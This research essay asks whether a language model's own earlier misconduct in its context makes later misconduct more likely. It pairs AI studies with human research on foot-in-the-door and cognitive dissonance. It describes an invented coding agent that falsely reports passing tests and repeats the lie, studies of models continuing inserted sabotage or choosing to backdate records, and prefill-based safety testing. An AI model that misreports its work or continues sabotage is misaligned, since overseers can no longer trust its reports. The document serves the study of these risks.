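# Whether a language model's own earlier outputs entrench its later misaligned behaviour

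## How a model's own words return to it, and what entrenchment would mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. So do agents, in which the model also takes actions such as running commands, editing files or sending email. In both cases, each reply becomes part of the model's context, which is all the text it reads before writing again.

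If a model misleads its user early in a conversation, or helps with something it should have declined, the record of that act stays in the context and may make further misconduct more likely. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people, who agree to a large request more readily after agreeing to a small one. Here, misaligned behaviour means conduct that the model's developers and a reasonable user would reject, such as deception, sabotage or help with harmful tasks. Entrenchment means a rise in later misaligned behaviour that occurs because the model's own earlier misaligned output is in the context.

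Entrenchment in this sense lasts only as long as the interaction. Using a model does not change its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. A new conversation starts without the bad reply, unless software carries the text across. Developers can also change the weights by training the model on records of misconduct, but that is a separate process.

### From tokens to turns

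A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the whole context as input and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. If c is the context and the reply consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of that reply is

P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

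where the upright bar means "given". From the second factor on, the model is already conditioning on its own words. A reply that opens with "Sure" has different likely continuations from one that opens with "Sorry".

A conversation works the same way. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who work with openly downloadable models, a chat is still one sequence of tokens. Software joins the messages, or turns, into a single text and adds markers showing where each one begins and what role it has, such as user (the person) or assistant (the model). Other roles cover instructions from whoever built the product and the output of tools, which are programs the model can call. The text ends with a marker that opens a new assistant turn, and the model continues from there. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

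OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, ranks these roles by authority. Developers outrank users, and assistant messages have no authority. OpenAI also instructs its models not to let lower-ranking content, explicitly including their own previous messages, affect how they interpret higher-ranking principles. Under this instruction, a model that has broken a rule once should apply it just as strictly the next time. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

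The model keeps nothing between replies. By default, the programmer's software sends the full conversation history with every request, according to *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its Claude models. This is common practice, but it can cause errors. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, describe a user who asked for code that used UMAP, a method for mapping complex data, and later told the model to use a different method, t-SNE. With its earlier reply in the context, the model copied a setting from the UMAP code into the t-SNE code, where it was a bug. The model wrote correct code when the earlier reply was left out. Huang and colleagues call this kind of carry-over "context pollution".

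Earlier replies can also help. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took 2,973 finished conversations in which five models had worked on tasks such as coding and arithmetic. They replaced every assistant reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last reply again. The average score rose slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. On tasks that a model either passes or fails, 303 of 595 failures became successes, while 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of those results would have changed on any second attempt, though control runs on one of the models showed gains beyond that. The study shows that a model's earlier replies affect its later ones, which entrenchment requires, but it measured only competence, so whether misconduct carries over the way a bug does remains open.

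The main obstacle to misconduct is safety training. Developers first train a model on a vast body of text, then on example conversations, and then reward it for replies that people, or other models applying written principles, rate as helpful and harmless. The most visible result is that the model refuses some requests. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has told the model that it is a library assistant and can output any book in full. When a user asks for the whole text of a story, the correct reply declines and offers a summary, because OpenAI's rules on creators' rights outrank the developer's instruction. Researchers can also count refusals. If a model nearly always refuses a request that opens a conversation, but grants the same request after an earlier bad reply, something in the conversation has weakened the refusal.

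Text under the assistant's label may not come from the model, because Anthropic and OpenAI both let programmers write earlier assistant messages themselves. Programmers can also use a prefill, which is the opening of an assistant message placed at the end of the input. The model continues from there as if it had written the opening itself. In Anthropic's example, the opening "The answer is (" makes the model begin with the letter of a multiple-choice answer. A safety tester can instead supply the first words of a harmful reply and see whether the model goes on. Among Claude models, prefills work only on version 4.5 and earlier, and requests that use them with newer models return an error.

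An agent goes through the loop many more times than a chatbot does. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model outputs either an answer to the user or a tool call, such as a command to run. If it outputs a tool call, the software executes it, appends the call and its output to the context, and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model writes a message to the user. (Bolin calls the whole cycle one turn, a broader use of the word than the one above.) Each new input contains the previous one unchanged, with more text at the end, so the log of an agent's past actions is also the input from which the model generates the next one.

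### A false report in three steps

In an invented example, a user asks a coding agent to repair a function that handles dates and then run the project's tests. The agent edits the file and runs the tests, and three fail.

| Step | What the context holds when the model starts to write | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The user's request, the agent's edits and commands, and the test program's output: 212 passed, 3 failed | All 215 tests pass. |
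| Question | All of the above, the false report under the assistant's label, and a question from the user about whether the time-zone tests passed | Yes, the time-zone tests pass. |
| Summary | All of the above, the second false statement, and a request for a summary to send to the team | The repair is complete and every test passes. |

When the model writes its report, the test output is the only evidence in the context about the result. By the time the user asks about the time-zone tests, the context contains both the output, which records three failures, and a sentence under the assistant's label that contradicts it. To answer honestly, the model only has to go by the output. By the time the model writes the summary, the context contains two false sentences and one true record, and the summary's readers may never see the log.

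Long tasks could make this worse. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so Codex uses compaction, which replaces the full conversation with a shorter version. Bolin describes an early form of this feature in which the model itself wrote a summary to replace the conversation. If such a summary kept the false claim that all tests pass but left out the raw output, the model would continue with the claim but without the evidence against it.

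Still, the exchange does not establish entrenchment. The model may have misread the test output the first time, and it might well misread it again when writing the summary, regardless of what it had written in between. To attribute the error in the summary to the earlier false statements, one has to compare this summary with the one the model writes from the same request and test output without those statements.

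### Continuation, escalation and self-justification

Discussions of the subject often run together three claims that need different evidence.

Continuation means that the model continues a bad course of action once it is in the context. In the invented case, the model's summary repeats the false report that the tests pass. Evidence of continuation would be a higher rate of false summaries when that report is in the context than when it is not.

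Escalation means that the later conduct is also worse than the earlier. The agent might delete the three failing tests, or fabricate a log in which they pass. To detect escalation, a researcher has to grade acts by severity in advance and offer the model a milder bad act alongside a worse one. Otherwise a rise in severity may only mean that the later request left room for more harm. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) builds such a choice into 100 short scenarios. In one, a student has paid for a leaked exam packet and studied from it. The model must then choose whether to notify the instructor, seal the packet away and ask the integrity office for a ruling, quietly keep using it, or share selected answers with allies. Quiet use counts as continuing the misconduct and sharing answers as escalating it.

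The results show why the distinction matters. In another scenario, a graduate student has been discarding inconvenient survey responses, and the student's advisor now asks for the raw data. When the instructions required consistency with past behaviour, 13 of 17 models took an unsafe action. Nine of those 13 chose the worst one available, backdating a document so that the exclusions would look planned, while the other four continued the misconduct without escalating it. Models do not always continue, however. Under neutral instructions, several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, chose no unsafe action in any of the 100 scenarios.

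Self-justification means that a model judges an act more favourably because the act is its own. To test for this, a researcher could ask the model to rate the accuracy of the false test report twice, once in the conversation where the model wrote it and once in a new conversation, where the report appears in a user's message with the test output attached. If the model is justifying itself, the first rating should be higher. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) ran comparisons of this kind in *Self-Attribution Bias* and found that models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it stood in an assistant turn than when a user presented it afresh. Telling a model that it had written the action did not by itself produce the effect.

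A model may continue a bad course of action without judging it good. The agent could write the false summary and then, when the user asks directly whether the first report was accurate, answer that it was not. A tendency to keep a text consistent with what came before would be enough to produce the summary. A model might also rate its own faulty code generously and still rewrite it on request. Experiments tend to measure either a model's actions or its judgments of them. Rodríguez Salgado had the models return only the label of an action, so the results don't show how they would have rated it. Khullar and colleagues collected ratings and approval decisions but did not test whether a generous rating leads to a worse next action.

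### The model's own output and inserted history

Entrenchment, by definition, concerns the model's own output, the text that the model under test generated in the current interaction. Most experiments instead use inserted history, which consists of earlier turns or actions that someone else wrote or edited and then presented as the record so far. They do this largely because spontaneous misconduct can be too rare to study. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues gave four Claude models opportunities to undermine research and found no unprompted sabotage. They also placed the models partway through tasks in which earlier actions had already started to undermine the work. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that in these tasks Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 3%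 for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6.

A second advantage of inserted history is that researchers can give the model the same situation with and without the bad act. This matters because, when a model misbehaves on its own, whatever in the situation made misconduct likely may also produce the next bad act. The drawback of inserting the act is that the model may face a record it would never have produced.

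Inserted records also vary considerably in how closely they resemble a record the model produced itself. Rodríguez Salgado put short summaries of past actions in the user's message, which is quite different from a log that the model built up itself. Even Huang and colleagues, who studied ordinary conversations, relied mainly on assistant replies already in their datasets and fed models their own replies only in a supplementary test.

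Some evidence suggests that the difference matters. Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when models rated actions they had just generated, and a much weaker bias, or none, when the actions came from other models or from people. A test of self-justification that uses only text the model did not write could therefore miss most of the effect. But the finding concerns how models judge actions, so it does not settle whether inserted histories also understate a model's tendency to continue its earlier behaviour.

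The newest Claude models can reason in writing before they answer, and software can send that reasoning back with later requests. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a block of reasoning stays valid only while everything before it remains unchanged. If a researcher edits an earlier message, Anthropic's system either rejects the request or drops the reasoning that came after the edit. Replacing a reply in the middle of a conversation can therefore also remove some of the model's later reasoning, so any change in behaviour might come from the new reply or from the missing reasoning.

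## What research on people found about small first steps

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who grant a small favour become more willing to grant a larger one. It is the closest human counterpart to entrenchment. The effect turned out to be smaller than the first experiments suggested and to depend more on circumstances, and psychologists still disagree about its cause.

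### The first experiments

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser of Stanford University introduced the effect in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). In their first experiment, a caller who claimed to represent a consumers' group telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked each to let five or six men into her home for two hours to go through the cupboards and list every household product. Of the 36 women who had never heard from the group before, 22.2% agreed, compared with 52.8% of another 36 who had answered a few questions about the soap they used in a call three days earlier.

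The experiment used two more groups of 36 to narrow down the cause. When the first call only introduced the caller and the organisation, 27.8% later accepted the visit, so familiarity had little effect. When the women agreed to answer the soap questions but the caller put off asking them, 33.3% accepted. Doing the small favour seemed to matter more than agreeing to it, although with groups this small, chance could explain much of the difference.

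In the first experiment, the same person made both requests, so some women might have felt an obligation to that caller. Freedman and Fraser therefore used a different person for each request in the second experiment. The first visitor asked residents to display a small sign or sign a petition, either for safe driving or for keeping California beautiful. About two weeks later, the second visitor asked each household to put a large, badly lettered sign reading "Drive Carefully" on its front lawn. Only 16.7% of residents with no earlier visitor agreed, compared with 76.0% of those first asked to display a small sign about safe driving. In the other three groups, where the second request involved a different cause, a different task or both, between 47.4% and 47.8% agreed.

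The results from those three groups are the hardest to explain. Someone who has signed a petition for a beautiful California has no particular tie to road safety, or to the stranger who now brings it up. Freedman and Fraser suggested that such a person may have come to see himself as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". This was a conjecture, since they had not measured anyone's self-image, but it guided much of the later research.

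### A small effect, with conditions

Later experiments rarely produced such large differences. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983), a meta-analysis by Beaman, Cole and colleagues, found a weak effect overall, and nearly half the studies showed no effect or one in the wrong direction. A second meta-analysis, Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon's *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), found that even under the best conditions the correlation between receiving a small first request and agreeing to the large one was .17. If half of all the people in an experiment agree to the large request, that correlation means about 58% of those who received the small request first agree, compared with 42% of those who didn't. Textbooks can give the impression of a larger effect. According to Macmillan's *Compliance*, a chapter for psychology students, the technique often doubles or even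 triples the share of people who agree.

Dillard and colleagues also found that the effect needs a prosocial topic, such as a charity or a public cause. Most of the people in these experiments did a small good deed and then faced a larger one, so the studies provide little evidence about whether a small wrong leads to a larger one, which limits any comparison with misconduct by language models. The effect also depended on whether the experimenters had offered an incentive for the first favour, but the time between the two requests made no overall difference.

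In *The Foot-in-the-Door Compliance Procedure* (1999), the psychologist Jerry Burger tried to explain why studies of the foot-in-the-door technique had found mixed results. His meta-analyses suggested that a small first request sets off several processes at once, some of which make people more likely to agree to a second request and some less likely. The technique works better when people actually do the first favour, when the requester tells them how helpful they are, and when the second request continues the first. It works worse when people learn that few others agree to such requests.

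A small first request can also make people less likely to agree to a larger one. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) had the second request come either immediately or two days later, and from either the same person or someone else. When the same person asked again immediately, people agreed less often than a control group that heard only the large request. In the other three combinations, they agreed more often than the control group. A plausible reason for the reversal is that people feel they have done their share and resent being pressed for more. An average over all delays, like the one in the 1984 meta-analysis, could easily hide a reversal that appears only with one kind of requester. In a chatbot conversation, the same user usually asks again straight away, so a model that became more compliant after small requests would differ from the people in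 this study.

The original result has not replicated well either. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* directly replicated *Compliance Without Pressure* in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013 it had no significant effect in either country, and people complied less overall than in 2003. The replication team also noted that no later study had found an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's original one.

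### Three explanations

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, from the 1960s, holds that people often lack direct knowledge of their own attitudes and infer them much as an onlooker would, from what they did and the circumstances. A woman who has answered a stranger's survey may conclude that she is a helpful person, and then act like one when the next stranger calls. If the first stranger paid her, the payment explains her behaviour and she learns little about herself. The theory does not assume that she feels discomfort or wants to be consistent.

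Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance does need discomfort. Festinger proposed in 1957 that people find it unpleasant to hold two thoughts that do not fit together, such as "I believe this" and "I said the opposite". They may relieve the tension by changing the belief. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, expressed the size of the tension as a function of

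D / (D + C)

where D is the sum of everything that clashes with the statement and C is the sum of everything that supports having made it, including rewards and threats. A larger bribe adds to C, which shrinks the fraction. The theory therefore makes a surprising prediction: the less people receive for saying something they do not believe, the more they should come to believe it.

To test this, Festinger and Carlsmith had male students at Stanford spend half an hour putting spools on a tray and emptying it again, then another half hour turning pegs. The experimenter then said that an assistant was absent and offered to hire the student to fill in. The job was to tell the next participant, who was really working for the experimenters, that the tasks had been enjoyable. Some students received one dollar and others twenty. A control group did not do this job. Afterwards, an interviewer who did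 not know which group each student was in asked them to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable).

The control group gave an average rating of −0.45, students paid twenty dollars to lie gave −0.05, and students paid one dollar gave +1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith also considered whether the students paid one dollar had persuaded themselves by arguing harder. They recorded the conversations and had two raters score them without knowing how much each student was paid. The students paid twenty dollars scored slightly higher on every measure, including persuasiveness, so extra effort could not explain the result.

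Each group had only 20 students, and the exclusions were uneven. Festinger and Carlsmith discarded 11 of their 71 participants, who had been suspicious, refused the money or told the next student the truth. Seven came from the one-dollar group and four from the twenty-dollar group. Someone who takes a dollar and then admits that the experiment was boring would probably not have come to enjoy it, so removing such people makes the remaining group look more persuaded.

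Dissonance theory fits this experiment better than it fits the original foot-in-the-door studies, because answering questions about soap doesn't clash with a person's opinions the way telling a lie does. A dissonance theorist can reply that the clash comes later, when a person who has just been helpful considers refusing the next request.

Robert Cialdini, a social psychologist who wrote the popular book *Influence* (1984), offered a broader account, in which people want to be consistent with what they have already said and done, and to appear so to others. He thought a commitment binds people most when they made it actively, publicly, voluntarily and with some effort. Their attitudes need not change. For example, a man may keep helping a charity because backing out would look bad, whatever he now thinks of it.

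The clearest support comes from the low-ball technique, in which a requester gets agreement first and reveals a drawback afterwards. Cialdini, Cacioppo and colleagues (1978), in *Low-Ball Procedure for Producing Compliance*, asked students to take part in an experiment. When the caller mentioned the 7 a.m. start at once, 31% agreed. When the caller got agreement first and then mentioned the hour, 56% agreed, and nearly all of them turned up. Burger and Caputo (2015) observe that textbooks present the technique as reliable, although some studies failed to find the effect. Burger and Petty (1981) found that the advantage disappeared if a different person revealed the drawback, which suggests that the students felt bound to a person more than to a task.

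### How psychologists tried to tell them apart

Self-perception and dissonance theory make the same prediction about the one-dollar lie, so the students' ratings alone cannot show which theory is right. Festinger would say that a student with little excuse for lying feels uncomfortable and changes his opinion. Bem would say that the student, seeing himself praise the tasks for almost nothing, concludes that he must have liked them. With twenty dollars, Festinger would expect the student to feel less discomfort, and Bem would expect him to infer less from his praise.

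Bem made the point with an experiment in *Self-Perception* (1967). He played students a recording about a participant in the original study and asked them to estimate how much that participant had enjoyed the tasks. The students had not done the tasks or lied about them, so they had no dissonance to relieve. As in the original study, the one-dollar condition was well above the other two, with an average estimate of +0.52, compared with −1.56 for the control condition and −1.96 for twenty dollars. Critics objected that the students, unlike the original participants, did not know how the participants had felt about the tasks before lying. Even so, Bem had shown that observers with no stake in the outcome can produce the pattern by inference alone.

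A better test had to detect the discomfort that dissonance theory assumes. In *Dissonance and the Pill*, Zanna and Cooper (1974) gave students an inactive pill before having them write an essay against their own views. They told some students that the pill would make them tense, some that it would relax them, and others that it would do nothing noticeable. If dissonance is a real feeling, a person who can blame the pill for it has no reason to change an opinion. Bem's theory gives no reason for the pill to matter. On a 31-point scale, students who had chosen to write the essay rated their agreement with its position at 9.1 when they expected no effect from the pill, 3.4 when they expected it to make them tense and 13.4 when they expected it to relax them. Students who had no choice gave ratings between 3.5 and 4.7, whatever they were told about the pill.

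In *Dissonance and Self-Perception*, Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977) then proposed that self-perception operates when an act goes a little further than a person's views, and dissonance when it contradicts them. They had students argue either for a position somewhat beyond their own that they still found acceptable, or for one they rejected. Both groups shifted their attitudes when they had a choice. Being able to blame their discomfort on the testing booth removed the shift only among students who had argued for a position they rejected. On this account, Bem's self-perception theory covers the small favours in foot-in-the-door studies, while Festinger's dissonance theory covers lies.

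Tests of self-perception in the foot-in-the-door literature gave mixed results. Snyder and Cunningham (1975) reasoned that if people infer their character from their acts, refusing a first request should make them less helpful later. In *To Comply or Not Comply*, they asked some people by telephone to answer eight questions, which almost anyone would agree to do, and others to answer fifty, which almost anyone would refuse. A second caller, from a different organisation, then asked everyone to answer thirty questions. Compared with people who had received no earlier call, those who had agreed to the short survey complied more often and those who had refused the long one complied less often, as Bem's self-perception theory predicts.

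The door-in-the-face technique, however, depends on refusal. The requester makes an excessive demand, accepts the refusal and then makes a smaller request. Dillard and colleagues found an effect of .15, almost the same as for the foot in the door, but only when the second request followed soon after the first. The usual explanation is that people feel obliged to return the requester's concession. In Snyder and Cunningham's study, the two requests came from different organisations, so the second was not a concession and only the earlier refusal could have an effect.

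Other findings count against a strict version of Bem's account. If people infer their character from their behaviour, a more demanding first favour should increase later compliance more, but the 1984 meta-analysis found no such relation. A later field experiment, *Self-Inference and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique*, varied both the size of the first request and whether people carried it out. Its results were compatible with some kind of self-inference, but not with self-perception theory as Bem had stated it. Dolinski (2009) objected that people ordinarily receive several requests a day and refuse some of them, so it is hard to see why one small favour for a researcher should shape how they see themselves for days when their other responses do not.

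The strength of the effect also differs between people. Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, asked some students to sign a letter supporting aid for the homeless, then telephoned days later about a food drive. Only students with a clear and stable idea of who they were showed the usual effect. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) used a questionnaire to measure how much people value consistency, and found that only those who valued it highly were affected by the first request. Both results suggest that the earlier act works through traits the person already has, and that an average across everyone conceals large differences.

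### The test in 39 laboratories

Much of the evidence for cognitive dissonance comes from one design, called induced compliance. Participants write an essay against their own opinion, and the experimenter either stresses that they are free to refuse or just tells them to begin. The standard prediction is that only those who feel free to refuse will change their minds, because the others can tell themselves they had no choice. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. The procedure was based on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper that had only ten people in each group and reported a very large effect.

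In most laboratories, the students wrote arguments for raising tuition fees at their own university. The researchers told one group that taking part was voluntary and simply instructed another to write. A third group was also free to refuse, but wrote about other policies that a future committee might examine. This group separates the effect of arguing against one's own view from the effect of choosing to write something. The table gives average ratings on nine-point scales, where higher numbers mean more of the named quality.

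| Condition | Felt free to decline | Support for the policy afterwards | Felt conflicted while writing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay against own view, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | 2.61 |
| Essay against own view, told to write | 4.44 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Neutral essay, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | 1.89 |

*On a five-point scale.

The students clearly noticed the difference in freedom, but it did not affect their opinions. The standardised difference between those who chose to write the essay and those told to was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), where 0.2 is conventionally considered small. Writing against their own view did shift opinions, with a standardised difference of 0.26 from writing a neutral essay. Students who were free to refuse still opposed the increase, but a little less firmly. Their support rose by 1.00 point from an earlier survey, compared with 0.47 points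 among those who wrote a neutral essay.

Vaidis and colleagues kept people who disobeyed the essay instructions in their main analysis. Earlier researchers had usually dropped them, which can create a false effect because people with the strongest opinions are the most likely to disobey and the least likely to change. Excluding them from this study did not change the result. Results also did not differ significantly between laboratories, although several of the laboratories had previously found the classic effect. Critics have pointed to changes in laboratory settings and in society, but the participants did feel freer when the experimenters intended them to.

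The absence of a choice effect removes the main evidence that free choice decides whether people bring their attitudes into line with an act. It fits Festinger's original idea, which concerned inconsistency, better than later versions that treat choice as central. Vaidis and colleagues argue that the results also count against Bem's self-perception theory, because students who wrote against their views reported more discomfort and conflict, and self-perception involves neither. Their argument is weakened by the results within the group that was free to refuse. Students there who felt more uncomfortable ended up less favourable to the policy, and discomfort did not account for the change of attitude, so it may have accompanied the change without causing it. The lack of a choice effect is a separate problem for Bem's theory, under which an act done under orders should tell people less about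 their own attitudes.

Vaidis and colleagues could not rule out a simpler explanation, that people who spend several minutes thinking up reasons for a policy may find some of those reasons convincing. This could happen even if they don't feel torn or draw any conclusion about their own character.

### From a bad decision to a worse one

In foot-in-the-door studies, the experimenter makes the second request larger. Research on decisions that go wrong comes closer to testing whether people entrench themselves in their earlier choices. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played an executive at an invented company. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, and the other half learned that a different executive had already chosen. All the students then saw how the chosen division had done over the following years and divided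 a further $20 million between the two.

Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail gave the failing division about $13 million. In the other three conditions, where the investment had succeeded or someone else had made it, students gave roughly $8 million to $9.5 million on average. Staw read this as self-justification, in which people put more money into a failing course to prove they had been right to begin it.

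Researchers call this escalation of commitment. It differs from escalation as defined earlier, because the students put more resources into the same course of action but did not move on to a worse kind of action. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled the later research and confirmed that people tend to commit more when they were personally responsible for the first decision, when money has already been spent, and when the project is close to completion.

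However, responsibility may not be the cause. A student who chose the consumer division presumably thought it was the better investment and may still have thought so after one bad report, whereas a student who inherited the decision had no such preference. *Preference-Based Escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) separated the effects of responsibility and preference. It found that people who had favoured the failing option kept investing in it whether or not they had made the decision, and that responsibility had no additional effect. Similarly, when a language model misbehaves twice of its own accord, the same underlying tendency may explain both acts, without the first having caused the second.

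Studies of dishonesty test more directly whether conduct gets worse. Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015), in *The Slippery Slope*, ran four studies in which people could cheat for money over several rounds. Participants whose rewards for cheating grew gradually cheated more than those whose rewards rose abruptly. Welsh and colleagues attributed this to moral disengagement, meaning the excuses people use to persuade themselves that a wrong is not really wrong. The effect was weaker among participants whom the researchers had prompted to be cautious and attentive to duties and possible losses.

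Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016) kept the temptation to lie constant in *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*. Eighty participants each advised a partner sixty times on how much money was in a jar of pennies. In one condition, advisers could earn more at their partner's expense by exaggerating the amount, and their exaggerations grew over the session. When lying helped only the partner, people still lied, but their lies did not grow.

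Twenty-five of the participants did the task in a brain scanner. Activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, weakened as they kept lying for their own benefit, and a sharper drop on one occasion predicted a larger increase in dishonesty on the next. Garrett and colleagues concluded that people lose their aversion to lying as they get used to it. This is the best human example of behaviour getting worse without anyone asking for more. But the experiment didn't test how people would behave in the later rounds if they hadn't lied in the earlier ones, so participants may also have become bolder because they learned that lying had no consequences.

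### When people swing the other way

An earlier act sometimes makes people less likely to act the same way again. In moral licensing, people who have done something good feel free to do something less good. In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, Monin and Miller (2001) found that participants who had first had a chance to reject sexist or racist statements were then more willing to say that a job suited a man or a white person. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies and found an average standardised effect of 0.31. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, and the estimate shrank considerably when Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for publication bias.

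Moral cleansing, the reverse of moral licensing, is more relevant to an agent that has already done something wrong. In moral cleansing, people try to make up for a bad act with a good one. Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) had 46 people write a story about themselves using flattering, neutral or unflattering words, then invited them to give to charity. On average, the flattering group gave $1.07, the neutral group $2.71 and the unflattering group $5.30. The sample was small, and Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014) failed to reproduce the licensing effect in three attempts.

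So neither consistency nor compensation always holds. In *Paying to Be Nice*, Gneezy, Imas and colleagues (2012) suggested that which one occurs depends partly on whether the first good deed was costly. People whose first good deed had cost them something went on behaving well, while people whose good deed had been free were more likely to behave less well afterwards. People may learn something about themselves from a costly act that they don't learn from a free one, which would fit Bem's account.

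### What the theories predict

The theories are easiest to tell apart when an experimenter changes one feature of the first act at a time. The table below assumes the usual form of each theory and a first act that has already happened. Some entries extend a theory to cases its supporters rarely tested, particularly for dishonesty and moral cleansing. For a language model, the first column corresponds to whether the model wrote the earlier reply or someone else inserted it.

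| Theory | Someone else performed the act | The person had no choice | The first act was larger | A different person makes the next request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-perception | Little effect, since the act reveals nothing about oneself | Weaker effect, since orders or payment explain the act | Stronger effect | Effect remains, since the self-image is the same |
| Cognitive dissonance | Little effect, since there is no clash with one's own conduct | Weaker effect in the standard version; the 39-laboratory study found no difference | Stronger effect if the act clashes more with one's views | Effect remains, since the conflict is internal |
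| Commitment and consistency | Little effect, since one has promised nothing | Weaker effect | Stronger effect if the act took more effort or was more public | Weaker effect if the commitment was to the first person |
| Growing used to dishonesty | Little effect, since one's own aversion has not worn down | No clear prediction | Weaker effect if a large first wrong provokes resistance; small steps work best | Effect remains |
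| Moral cleansing | No need to make amends | Less need to make amends | Better conduct afterwards, to make up for a worse act | Effect remains if the aim is to restore one's self-respect |

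## Isolating the effect of the model's own words

In a model's logs, misconduct may be much more common right after earlier misconduct. This doesn't establish entrenchment, because the same pattern appears in conversations where earlier turns don't influence later ones.

### Why bad turns follow bad turns anyway

In a large, hypothetical set of conversations, half carry a 40% chance of misconduct at every turn, perhaps because the user has raised a subject that the model's safety training covers poorly. The other half carry a 2% chance at every turn. In both halves, nothing the model writes affects what it writes later.

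Over the whole set, 21% of turns are bad. The chance that a turn is bad, given that the turn before it was bad, is

(½ × 0.40 × 0.40 + ½ × 0.02 × 0.02) / 0.21 ≈ 38%

After a good turn, the chance is

(½ × 0.60 × 0.40 + ½ × 0.98 × 0.02) / 0.79 ≈ 16%

A bad turn is more than twice as likely after a bad turn as after a good one, although no turn has influenced another. About 95% of bad turns occur in the conversations with the 40% rate, so a bad turn is strong evidence that a conversation belongs to that half. A long run of good turns is evidence that it belongs to the other half, and after five in a row, the chance of a bad turn is only 5%.

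Looking only at turns that follow misconduct creates a selection problem, because those turns tend to come from conversations that were prone to misconduct from the start. Research on failing investments had the same problem, because people who kept funding a division may have preferred it all along. Comparing only conversations on the same topic would reduce this bias, but only if the researcher can identify what made the model prone to misbehave, which may be just the wording of a request.

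Long tasks can mislead in another way. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a model that gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before. The chance of completing H steps without a mistake is pᴴ, which falls to a chosen level s when

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, about half of its attempts will contain an error by step 69. The share of failed tasks rises with task length even though the model is no worse at step 69 than at step 1. Evidence of entrenchment therefore has to come from measuring how the error rate at a given step changes when researchers change the earlier steps.

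### The comparison that removes the problem

The remedy is to alter the model's earlier reply and leave the user's turns alone. The effect of the bad reply is then

effect = P(M | U, B) − P(M | U, N)

where M is misconduct in a later turn, U is the user's turns, B is the model's own bad reply and N is a neutral replacement, such as "Acknowledged". A positive number means entrenchment. A negative one would mean that the model behaves better after a lapse, as people sometimes do in moral cleansing.

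Both terms use the same conversations, so whatever made them prone to misconduct is present in both. In the invented set, a researcher could take every conversation with a bad opening reply, replace that reply and generate the next turn again. Since 95% of these conversations have the 40% rate, the next turn would be bad 38% of the time with or without the original reply, and the estimated effect would correctly be zero.

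The formula doesn't specify what to do with the turns after the replaced reply. If the bad reply came in turn 3 and the researcher measures misconduct in turn 8, the model wrote the replies in between with the bad one in its context. Keeping those replies can preserve part of the bad reply's influence even after it is replaced, while regenerating them includes that influence in the measured effect. The researcher must also decide whether to keep the user's messages, since a real user would have reacted differently to "Acknowledged" and an attacker adapts each new request to the last reply. Holding the user's messages fixed isolates the model's side of the exchange but ignores any effect that works through the user.

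Several explanations remain possible after testing only a neutral replacement, so a thorough experiment needs more conditions. The table shows them for the hypothetical coding agent that reported "All 215 tests pass" when three had failed.

| Condition | What the context contains | What the comparison can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Own text | The false report, as the model wrote it | Nothing alone; this is the case to explain |
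| Same text inserted | The same sentence under the assistant's label, placed there by a researcher | That the situation behind the first lie also produces the later one, if the researcher uses conversations where the model had been honest |
| Same text credited to another model | The sentence, introduced as a different agent's report | That a false report has the same effect whichever model wrote it |
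| Same text in the user's turn | The user states that all 215 tests pass | That the model goes along with any false claim in its context |
| Safe reply | An honest report of the three failures | That the model's later conduct is the same whether it was honest or not |
| Neutral replacement of equal length | Filler as long as the false report | That the amount of text matters and its content does not |
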